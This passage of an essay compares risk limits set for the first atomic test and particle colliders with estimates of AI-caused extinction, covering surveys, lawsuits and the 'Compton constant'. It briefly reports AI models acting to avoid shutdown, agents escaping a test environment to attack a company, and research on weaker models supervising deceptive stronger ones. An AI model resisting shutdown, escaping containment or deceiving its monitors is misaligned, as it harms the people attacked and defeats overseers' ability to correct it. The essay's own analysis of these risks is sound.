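| Jaffe and colleagues, strangelets, revised | 2 in 100 billion; 2 in a million; 1 in 100,000 | bounds | ten years | 0.12; 12,000; 60,000 |
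| Dar and colleagues, supernovas | 2 in 100 million | bound | ten years | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 in a million | bound | ten years | 12,000 |
| Posner's assumption | 1 in 10 million | average of two bounds, used as an estimate | one year | 600 |
| Posner's break-even point | 8 in 100 million | limit implied by his sum | one year | about 480 |
| **Any collider** | | | | |
| Tegmark and Bostrom | 1 in a trillion | bound | one year | 0.006 |
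| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | limit | one year | 6 |
| Kent, negligible risk | well below 1 in 6 billion | limit | whole experiment | well below 1 |
| Kent, from waste policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | limit | one year | 0.000006 |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | limit | one year | 0.00001, counting future lives |
| **LHC** | | | | |
| Dar and colleagues, heavy nuclei | about 1 in 1,000 | bound | planned run | 6.5 million |
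| Ord and colleagues | 1.5 in 10 million | limit, for illustration | whole operation | 1,000 |
| Ord's own figure | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | estimate | whole operation | 6,500 to 650,000 |

### Whether physics makes a limit unnecessary

Most of the physicists thought this exercise was beside the point. Jaffe and colleagues held that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" every disaster scenario at RHIC, and regarded the cosmic-ray bounds as secondary. They warned that no bound is possible if a critic looking for a worst case may assume arbitrarily bad physics. When Hemel took Posner's figures to physicists at Harvard, one told him the risk was "for all intents and purposes, zero". Another, Gary Feldman, said weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk is above zero.

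If the probability of catastrophe really is zero, the experiment passes every limit. But someone who relies on theory alone can expect fewer than one death among 6 billion people only if the chance that the theory is wrong and disaster follows is below 1 in 6 billion.

The theorists had an argument that might reach such numbers, because a dangerous strangelet would have to meet several conditions at once. Suppose a physicist gave each of the four that Jaffe and colleagues listed a chance of 1 in 1,000 and treated them as independent. The chance that all four hold would be

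0.001⁴ = 10⁻¹²,

or 0.006 expected deaths. With 1 in 100 for each, the product is 10⁻⁸, which allows 60. The panel gave no such numbers, and the arguments about stability and charge share the same models, so the conditions are not fully independent. The example shows that theory can support a very small risk, and that the answer moves by a factor of 10,000 when each judgement moves by ten.

Kent did not try to settle this. He allowed that relying on theory alone might be defensible, but said the public had originally heard a different argument. He quoted Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, two Harvard physicists who thought RHIC was safe, as saying that the word "unlikely", however often people repeat it, is not enough to calm fears of total disaster.

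Kent also understood that the bounds were not estimates. Dar and colleagues, and at first the Brookhaven panel, claimed that the bounds could reassure people without any help from theory. Kent concluded that they could not, which seems right, but it does not follow that RHIC should have stayed switched off.

### Whether anything could meet such limits

The hardest objection for Kent is that his limits might stop research. He replied that regulators already work with a one-in-a-million risk for small accidents, and that scientists could push the risk from a single mechanism many orders of magnitude lower if they tried. He argued that at RHIC, more theoretical work and perhaps some cautious experiments before the full programme could almost certainly have tightened the bounds a great deal. He added that people could revise a strict policy later if it proved impossible to apply. He accepted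 that some interesting experiments might have to wait or might never happen.

This reply underestimates the difficulty that Ord and colleagues identified. Take a safety argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw. To meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the yearly chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below

10⁻¹⁵ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion. A physicist might believe that, but it would be hard to justify with a calculation.

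The weaker of the vacuum-decay bounds, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, is below even the limit that counts future lives. But Tegmark and Bostrom showed that it ignored the observer selection effect, and their replacement bound, one in a trillion a year, is a thousand times higher than the limit that counts only people alive today.

A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would probably forbid any experiment for which physicists could describe a plausible route to disaster, unless several independent arguments ruled that route out. It would still allow ordinary activities such as dropping a pencil, for which nobody can describe such a route. Some people would welcome that rule, while others would say it gives survival too much weight, since few of us try to maximise our own life expectancy and many enjoy risky pleasures. Kent called this view arguable, but he thought policy should count lives because more people share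 that value, and hold it more strongly, than most others. Dangerous sports also differ from such experiments because they mainly put the participant's own life at risk.

Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a threshold such as 10⁻²⁰. A looser requirement is that expected deaths stay well below one. This can be justified without the nuclear-waste comparison or any view about future generations. With 8 billion people, it means the probability of catastrophe must be well below 1 in 8 billion for the whole experiment. Even that is hard to demonstrate from evidence alone, as the strangelet bounds show.

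## Who may take such a risk on behalf of everyone?

Even if everyone accepted the same limit on the chance of catastrophe, someone would still have to decide whether an experiment met it. In the three physics cases, the people who wanted to run the experiment judged its safety themselves or chose the judges, and hardly anyone else could stop it.

### How the three decisions were made

In 1942 Compton and Oppenheimer decided between themselves to continue work on the bomb while the theorists checked whether it could ignite the air. The question then seems to have stayed among the project's scientists and administrators. James Conant, an unelected civilian, had heard of it by the time of the test. There seems to be no record of anyone telling President Roosevelt, or Harry Truman, who had been president for three months at the time of the test. General Groves could have told his superiors in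 conversation, so the lack of a record does not prove that they never knew.

The scientists could not ask the public without revealing the bomb to Germany. But secrecy was no reason to keep the danger from Roosevelt or Truman, who both knew about the bomb. The presidents were also better placed than the physicists to decide whether the bomb was worth the risk, because that depended on how likely Germany was to build one and what losing the war to it would mean.

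The collider laboratories worked in public, but they chose their own reviewers. Brookhaven's director picked the four physicists who reviewed RHIC. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had already told readers of *Scientific American* that a runaway strangelet was implausible. Kent objects that theoretical physicists and administrators developed the criteria Brookhaven used to justify going ahead, without involving professional risk managers or broader representatives of the public.

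Governments had more say at CERN. In 2008, each of its 20 member states had one vote on the CERN Council, which decides most matters by simple majority. The outside scientists who endorsed the 2008 safety review sat on a committee that advises the Council. European governments could therefore have delayed the LHC if enough of them had agreed. But the member states had only about 7% of the world's population. Even the United States, which had put $531 million into the LHC, could attend Council meetings but not vote.

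The German parliament could get advice from its own research service as well as from CERN. In *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008), Daniel Lübbert, a physicist in that service, examined whether black holes from the collider were a danger. He finished the paper ten days after CERN published its review and revised it on 5 September, five days before the LHC started.

### What consent could mean

Nobody can ask billions of people for permission, and if everyone had to agree, any one person could block any experiment. People also impose small risks on strangers every day without asking. Drivers put pedestrians in slight danger, and most pedestrians accept this because they travel by road themselves, legislatures set speed limits, and insurers pay for injuries. Pedestrians have consented to the rules, at least through their representatives, but not to each journey.

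Kent's main procedural proposal would bring dangerous experiments closer to this arrangement. He wanted people to agree on limits in advance, and researchers to start investigating whether an experiment could meet those limits well before it was due to begin. He did not expect complete agreement. He objected that each decision depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory consulted, and that those standards might not match the views of the public or of risk professionals.

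Setting the limit in advance matters because someone who already knows the risk bound can choose a limit that the experiment will pass. The Brookhaven memo on the asteroid test, which would accept any risk smaller than that of a large asteroid impact, dates from February 2000, four months after the panel published its first bounds. The people discussing the test may have been sincere, but the laboratory had already built the collider, and a stricter test might have left it idle.

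Kent warned that if scientists call a risk low without comparing it with any agreed threshold, people may reasonably suspect a public relations exercise. He cites the physicist Francesco Calogero, who asked in a 2000 article whether a planned experiment might destroy the Earth. Calogero worried that this way of handling public fears makes all scientists lose credibility on questions of risk, including those not involved in the experiment. Public debate and policy then become less informed and less rational. In 1946, Percy Bridgman had feared a similar loss of trust.

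In 2003 Kent criticised the habit of treating every risk analysis "as an exercise in justifying this foregone conclusion". In 2010 the CERN theorist John Ellis applied the phrase "foregone conclusion" to the LHC reviews. Someone who already distrusted CERN would have taken this as an example of the habit Kent criticised.

### Reviewers with no stake

Kent also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate, but they may be hard to find. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there to do research, and Johnson describes the other half as an extended network of their friends and acquaintances. He cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists and found a restrictive, cohesive community whose members want to know one another. A young theorist who publicly called the LHC dangerous would risk offending the people who review her papers and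 decide whether to hire her.

A group this close is also prone to groupthink. Each member takes the others' confidence as evidence, and members with doubts keep them to themselves, so the group can become overconfident without anyone lying.

The reviewers live on the Earth too, which is a good reason to think that they would not knowingly hide a serious danger, but it is weaker protection against small risks. Many people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying in return for the work of a lifetime. A physicist who accepts that chance by running a collider gets the work, but 6 billion other people run the same risk for much less benefit. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others would bear most of the harm.

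Kent's own paper shows how hard it would be to exclude everyone with a connection to CERN. In the acknowledgements he thanks CERN for financial support, which evidently did not stop him from criticising the head of its strangelet panel. A workable rule would have to distinguish a grant from a job at the laboratory or a career that depends on the collider.

### The laboratories' answer

The laboratories argued in their defence that only people trained in particle physics could judge whether a collision might make a strangelet or a black hole, and noted that the reviewers had published their arguments for anyone to check.

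In the summer of 2008 Otto Rössler, a German biochemist, warned that black holes from the LHC could swallow the Earth. KET, the committee that represents Germany's particle physicists, replied publicly on 1 August with *Der LHC ist sicher* ("The LHC is safe", 2008), which ruled out such black holes altogether. Hermann Nicolai, who directed a German institute for gravitational physics, examined Rössler's paper at the request of a CERN physicist and concluded that it would not pass review at a serious journal.

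Rössler's case supports the laboratories' claim about expertise, because finding the faults in his argument took someone who knew general relativity well. But several of the people who found mistakes in the RHIC papers were not particle physicists. The cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the reviewers had ignored the observer selection effect. This was a mistake in reasoning about evidence, and particle physicists are no better trained in that than many other people.

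Openness also worked better than the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Kent could criticise the Brookhaven panel's report because it was published, and the panel revised it. But publication gave outsiders no power to act on the mistakes they found. When the panel revised its bounds, nobody outside the government could make the government reconsider its approval of RHIC.

### The lawsuits

A few private citizens asked the courts to intervene and lost every case. Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* helped start the RHIC controversy, sued over that collider in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. On 21 March 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a Spanish science writer. They alleged that the collider could make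 a strangelet, a black hole or a magnetic monopole that would destroy the Earth. They asked for a four-month delay after CERN issued its latest safety review, and for a ban until somebody showed the machine was reasonably safe.

The plaintiffs named CERN as a defendant, along with the American agencies that had helped pay for the LHC. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case on 26 September, 16 days after the collider started, because the plaintiffs had not shown that an American court could hear it. The only possible basis she found was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental impact of any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the human environment.

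Gillmor had to decide whether the American share of the project was large enough to count. The agencies had paid $531 million of a construction cost of $5.84 billion:

531 ÷ 5,840 ≈ 9%.

Other courts had found that federal funding of 6% and 10% was too little to make a project a major federal action. The Americans had helped to build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 magnets and two of its four detectors, but had no say in running it. Gillmor also refused to count money that the agencies had budgeted for later years. She concluded that there had been no major federal action and that the court therefore had no jurisdiction.

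She called the debate "of concern to more than just the physicists", but held that Congress had not passed the Act to bring it into federal court. She quoted a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that policy disagreements belong in the political process. Even if the plaintiffs had won on this point, the Act would only have required the agencies to write a study, not to abandon the project.

Wilczek also submitted a brief in the case as an outside expert, with two Harvard physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for the physicists on appeal, Wagner had misread their first submission as support for his side. In the appeal brief, the physicists urged the judges to uphold the dismissal because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

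Three Ninth Circuit appeal judges agreed in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, decided on 24 August 2010. To have standing, a person must show a credible threat of harm, a link between the harm and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that winning would help. The judges called Wagner's fear speculative and added that the American government did not control the LHC. CERN was not a party to the case because nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have affected it.

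Opponents in Europe also lost in court. On 26 August 2008 a group led by Rössler took CERN to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which summarily rejected the case the same day. The administrative court in Cologne ruled against another opponent, a German woman, on 8 September, two days before the LHC started, and she lost her appeals. On 18 February 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports the court's finding that she could not explain coherently how the disaster she feared would happen. The court also noted that scientists overwhelmingly considered the experiments safe.

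### Why no court weighed the physics

Johnson (2009) observed in *The Black Hole Case* that jurisdictional problems had kept courts from deciding any lawsuit over the collider on its merits. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, where the collider is, and American law applied only to the small American share of the project.

The rules on standing and evidence add another difficulty. A claimant must show that a danger is credible before a court will hear evidence on how credible it is. This is usually easy for a leaking chemical plant, but for a black hole it takes expert testimony, and nearly all the experts thought the collider was safe. The people who sued were also poorly placed to make the case. Wagner told an American comedy programme that the chance of disaster was 50%, because the LHC would either destroy the Earth or not. Kent and Plaga had much better arguments, but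 they made them in scientific papers, not in court.

A German court did eventually address the danger itself. The claimant in the Constitutional Court case seems to have tried again, and lost in Cologne in 2011 and on appeal in October 2012. NBC News' *German court rules that collider won't destroy Earth* quotes a statement from the state's justice ministry that CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 ruled out a hazard according to the state of science. If the court relied only on those reports, it did not test the physics either, but accepted the word of the organisation that the claimant wanted to stop.

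### How a judge could review physics she cannot check

Johnson expected judges to face more cases of this kind, including some about genetic engineering and artificially intelligent machines, and thought they needed a way to decide them. American courts can order people to stop activities that endanger life. In 1946 a federal appeals court considered a coal mine that might make the ground sink under a railway. The judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

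That principle is too strict for colliders, since taken literally it would forbid almost everything, including running the railway. The usual alternative is to weigh the probability and size of the harm against what would be lost by stopping the activity. Johnson argues that this method fails when the harm is the end of the world. If a judge treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero is enough to win the case, and if she rounds a tiny probability down to zero, no case can succeed. Johnson thinks expert witnesses do not solve the problem, because every potential expert has a personal stake.

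*The Black Hole Case* suggests that a judge examine how the experts reached their assurance of safety, without trying to check the physics. It sets out four lines of inquiry that a judge could have applied to the LHC.

1. **Could the underlying theory be defective?** New theories undermined the physicists' 1999 assurance about black holes within two years, and a judge can follow that history without understanding the equations.
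2. **Could the scientific work be faulty?** She can ask which mistakes critics have found, whether the reviewers corrected them, and which objections they have not answered. Giddings and Mangano, for example, did not answer all of Plaga's.
3. **Were people credulous or neglectful?** She can ask whether anyone tried hard to show that the danger was real, or whether each reviewer relied on the others.
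4. **Could bias or influence have affected the result?** She can ask who chose and paid the reviewers, and what a warning would have cost them.

Judges already ask such questions about doctors, accountants and engineers whose work they could not do themselves. The method's weakness is that, in Ord and colleagues' terms, the judge learns about the chance that the safety argument is flawed but not about the chance of disaster if it is. If evidence of bias were enough for a ban, judges would have to stop many harmless experiments, because insiders usually review them. It would be more proportionate to delay an experiment while people the laboratory did not choose review the danger. Wagner and Sancho's request for a four-month delay was fairly close to this.

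### When an agency judges its own experiment

A lawsuit over RHIC, an American collider, raises a different problem, because the Department of Energy funded the machine and its laboratory commissioned the safety review. American agencies set strict limits for private companies, but Johnson points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that the law lets agencies decide whether their own experiments are safe enough.

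People can sue the federal government only where it has given up its immunity, and the two main laws that might help leave a gap between them:

- The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim money for injuries that government employees cause. It does not let a court stop an activity beforehand, and it excludes decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, such as whether an experiment's risk is acceptable.
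- The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review how agencies make rules and decide individual cases. It says almost nothing about agencies that run experiments. Its general clauses could cover them, but judges can easily decline to apply them.

Congress passed both laws in the summer of 1946. Agencies did not yet run large scientific programmes, and Johnson thinks nobody intended the gap.

The gap also affects much less exotic dangers than strangelets. NASA powers some of its spacecraft with plutonium, and critics say that one breaking up in the atmosphere could cause millions of cancers. In 1997, opponents went to court in Hawaii over the Cassini probe, which launched that October and carried plutonium to Saturn.

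Johnson argues that agencies are likely to misjudge such risks because they want their programmes to continue and because people, including scientists, are bad at judging rare disasters. RHIC's later history supports him. The panel calculated its bounds for ten years of running, but the collider ran from 2000 to 2026. Johnson found in 2016 that the laboratory had upgraded the machine and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. The extra years may well have added no danger, but nobody outside the Department could require it to check whether they had.

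Johnson proposes that courts hear lawsuits against agencies whose activities might plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, and that judges decide these cases without their usual deference to the agency's opinion. Judges, unlike the agencies, have no programme to protect. The main objection is the one Gillmor quoted, that such choices belong to the political process. Johnson answers that politicians are unlikely to take seriously a danger that sounds like science fiction. That is often true, though the German parliament's research service did examine the LHC.

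Johnson's proposal would work better combined with Kent's. A judge who has to decide how much risk is too much, with no standard to apply, is making a political choice she was not elected to make. If a legislature had already set the limit, she would only have to decide whether the agency had shown that its experiment stayed within it, which is closer to what judges normally do.

American courts had no jurisdiction over CERN, so neither proposal would have let them stop the LHC. CERN's member governments could have adopted Kent's limits and required outside reviewers, but people in other countries would still have had no vote.

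## How do estimates of catastrophe from AI compare with these figures?

The physicists argued over probabilities such as 2 in 100 million. AI researchers usually estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparable, in whole percentages, most often 10%. None of these estimates rests on a physical bound like the ones the collider reviewers derived from the Moon and supernovas.

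### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey. According to its *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led the survey four times since 2016. In her main question on this subject, she asks how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no time limit, and it also covers a future in which everybody survives but people permanently lose control of their affairs.

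In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Other respondents saw different wordings. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

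AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The team also pooled answers to three wordings from 1,489 people, of whom 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

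The median doubled between the two surveys, but this probably overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median reaches 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023 the share who said 10% or more was already between 38% and 51%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Nine in ten invitees did not reply, and those who did may be either more worried or less worried than the rest. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because it took addresses from conferences where those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results appeared.

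Who is asked can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard University asked the audience a similar question beforehand. The median answer fell in the range of 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the audience had chosen to attend and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

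In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. Portfolio points out that this is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since someone can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still think more often about other problems.

### What forecasters answer

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

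Neither set is an overall estimate. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, and that progress will otherwise be slow, would get roughly

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%

by 2100. The catastrophe is also smaller than the one AI Impacts asked about, since up to nine-tenths of humanity could survive it.

Estimates depend heavily on the size of the disaster in question. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

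### Laboratory heads and leading researchers

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems act as humans intend, agreed. He put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", a period that ends in 2036. His figure was misreported within about a week, whereas Buck's was misreported only after decades. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the period as "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then described his estimate as a forecast for 2030.

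Other researchers soon gave their own figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a time span, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

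Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Irving and Nanda as part of a series. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers admit their sample is unrepresentative, because they found people through their own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and people from safety teams were overrepresented.

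Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. That could include disasters that most people survive and disasters that people cause deliberately with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, possibly within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him.

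*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, lists eleven well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom". They range from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. The review warns that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe, depending on the speaker. But different definitions alone can hardly explain a ten-thousandfold difference between two specialists.

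### How people arrive at the numbers

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a theory of how fast hot air gains and loses energy, but AI researchers have no equivalent theory of whether a very capable system would escape control. They have to judge a chain of questions, such as whether anyone will build such a system, whether it will pursue goals nobody intended, whether people will fail to notice and correct it, and whether that failure will be catastrophic.

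Suppose someone answers these with 70%, 50%, 60% and 50%. The product is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 10%.

A more worried colleague who says 90%, 70%, 80% and 70% gets about 35%. A calmer one who says 40%, 20%, 30% and 20% gets about 0.5%. None of these answers is unusual, yet the results differ by a factor of about 70. Many people probably don't do even this calculation and just report how worried they are.

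The judgements are based on some evidence. In laboratory experiments, models have taken steps to avoid being shut down. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face after escaping an isolated test environment. These observations are evidence about whether AI systems do things that nobody intended, but much weaker evidence about whether people would fail to stop a more capable system, or how many would die if they failed.

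The cosmic-ray argument has no counterpart for AI either, because nothing like advanced AI has occurred in nature. Years of using weaker AI systems are a poor substitute, much as low-energy collisions could not show what would happen at higher energies.

Shendruk objects that the 10% has no data behind it and lends false authority to a wild claim. She is right that nobody has counted past cases, but the lack of data is an equally strong objection to a confident claim that the risk is tiny. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, an AI estimate resembles P(X | ¬A), the probability of catastrophe without a sound safety argument. The physicists had safety arguments that could push their probabilities far below that level.

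The fact that many people estimate 10% is weak evidence for that figure, because they have read one another's estimates. Kauk asked 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and notes that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

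### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on the collider problem, wants AI companies to replace such opinions with calculations. In 2025 he proposed that they calculate the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence, a system that surpasses people at everything. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told *The Guardian* (report archived by News Sniffer). He hoped that if several companies agreed on a value, governments would find the political will for worldwide safety rules.

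In the study behind the proposal, Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in simple contests, then used the results to estimate how often a chain of such supervision would work.

*The Guardian* reported that Tegmark had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This figure applies only if someone builds such a system, and it seems to assume that people would depend on the kind of supervision that Engels and colleagues studied. Their estimated failure rates for a system considerably stronger than its supervisor ran from about 48% to 91%, depending on the task, so 90% is near the top of their range. They did not offer any of these rates as the Compton constant. They wrote that more realistic tests would be needed, and acknowledged that their models deceived on instruction, which may differ from how a deceptive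 system would behave.

To get from 90% to a probability of catastrophe, one has to multiply by the chance that somebody builds superintelligence and by the chance that losing control of it ends in catastrophe. With 30% for the first and 50% for the second, the result is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5%.

Engels and colleagues list Amodei's 10–20% as an estimate of the Compton constant, but his figure seems to be about things going badly overall, not only loss of control. They also cite Hinton as expecting loss of control by default. That is compatible with his 10% estimate for extinction, because loss of control and extinction are different outcomes.

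A single value would not be enough if people have to keep control again and again. Suppose that every interval of length τ brings a new occasion on which control could fail for good, with probability *p* each time. Engels and colleagues give the chance that humans are still in control after a time *t* as

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

The time after which this chance has fallen to one half, which they call the control half-life, is

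τ × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p).

With one such occasion a year, the half-life is 6.6 years if *p* is 10%, 69 years if *p* is 1%, and about 231,000 years if *p* is three in a million. Society can therefore reduce the danger by lowering *p* or by making the occasions rarer.

Like the formula for yearly risks, this one treats the occasions as independent and equally risky. It may overstate the risk if a method that has controlled one system will probably control the next similar one, and it understates the risk if each new system is harder to control than the last. The formula should not be applied to the AI Impacts figures, because the question behind them already covers the whole future.

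### The AI figures compared

Compton's figure is included in the table for comparison. Everything else in it is an estimate.

| Who gave it | Figure | Outcome | Period | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (1,321 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none stated | estimate |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (general wording) | median 10%, mean 18.3% | the same | none stated | estimate |
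| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.08%; 1%; 2% | more than 10% of people die | by 2030; 2050; 2100 | estimate, if AI progress is slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 1%; 5%; 10% | the same | by 2030; 2050; 2100 | estimate, if AI progress is rapid |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative (over 270 experts) | 10% | over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | five years | estimate, without more safeguards |
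| LeCun | below 0.01% | "doom", variously defined | none stated | estimate |
| Hinton | 10% | extinction | possibly a decade | estimate |
| Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | none stated | estimate |
| Hubinger | over 10% | extinction | a decade | estimate |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | estimate |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | none stated | estimate |
| Williams, as reported | 70% | extinction | three years | estimate, without regulation or a slowdown |
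| Tegmark, as reported | 90% | an existential threat | none stated | estimate, if superintelligence exists |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "doom", variously defined | none stated | estimate |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million | the Earth vaporised | one test | limit |

The AI Impacts survey offers limited evidence about how much risk researchers would accept. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of researchers chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If the people who answered this question were similar to those who estimated the risk, at least 17% must have given a 10% chance or more of the worst outcomes without preferring a slower pace. They may accept a risk that large for the sake of the benefits, or they may doubt that slowing down would reduce it.

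### Set against Compton's limit

The 10% from the latest AI Impacts survey is

0.10 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 33,000

times the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton. The ratio compares an estimate with a limit. It means that someone who believes the 10%, and who would have stopped where Compton reportedly said he would, faces a risk 33,000 times too high.

This does not mean that AI is 33,000 times as dangerous as the first atomic test, because there is no good estimate of the test's danger to compare with.

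Compton's figure also covers only the destruction of the Earth by one project, while the survey covers every future advance in AI and includes outcomes that people survive. Hubinger's figure is easier to compare with Compton's because it concerns extinction within a fixed time. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, so each day's risk would be roughly ten times Compton's limit.

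Some of the lower estimates are also far above the limit. The forecasting panel's lowest figure, 0.08% by 2030, is 267 times the limit, though it is for a catastrophe that most people might survive. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% is 33 times the limit. His estimate could be below the limit, since he gave only a ceiling, but it is hard to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a billion in a survey answered in percentages.

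A person who starts at 10% would need a very strong safety argument to get down to Compton's limit. Even if catastrophe were impossible whenever the argument was sound, the chance of a flaw would have to be below

0.000003 ÷ 0.10 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000.

Ord and colleagues thought 1 in 1,000 a realistic figure for the LHC's safety case.

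## Do these precedents limit the risk AI developers may take?

People who want AI companies to slow down or stop sometimes cite the first atomic test. Their argument, written out in full, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physicists would accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world, even in a war against Nazi Germany.
2. AI researchers and company heads put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at several percent or more.
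3. Nothing about AI justifies a limit thousands of times looser.
4. AI developers should therefore not go ahead until they have shown that the risk is far lower.

Max Tegmark draws on the test most directly. He told *The Guardian*, in the article stored by News Sniffer, that companies building superintelligence "have to calculate the percentage". He did not say what percentage should make them stop, but he co-founded the institute that published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in building powerful AI.

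Jason Matheny, when he directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a more general lesson from the test. "We should do better," he wrote in a message that CSET reproduces. He wanted careful risk assessments before anyone applied AI to missile warning, for example. He also wrote that physicists did not show why ignition was impossible until after the test, which is true of LA-602 but overlooks Bethe's work in 1942.

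Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, reaches the same conclusion by reasoning from nuclear power instead of the bomb. He said in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

### Whether the argument needs Compton

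The limit of three in a million was at most Compton's own view, not one the physicists set as a group.

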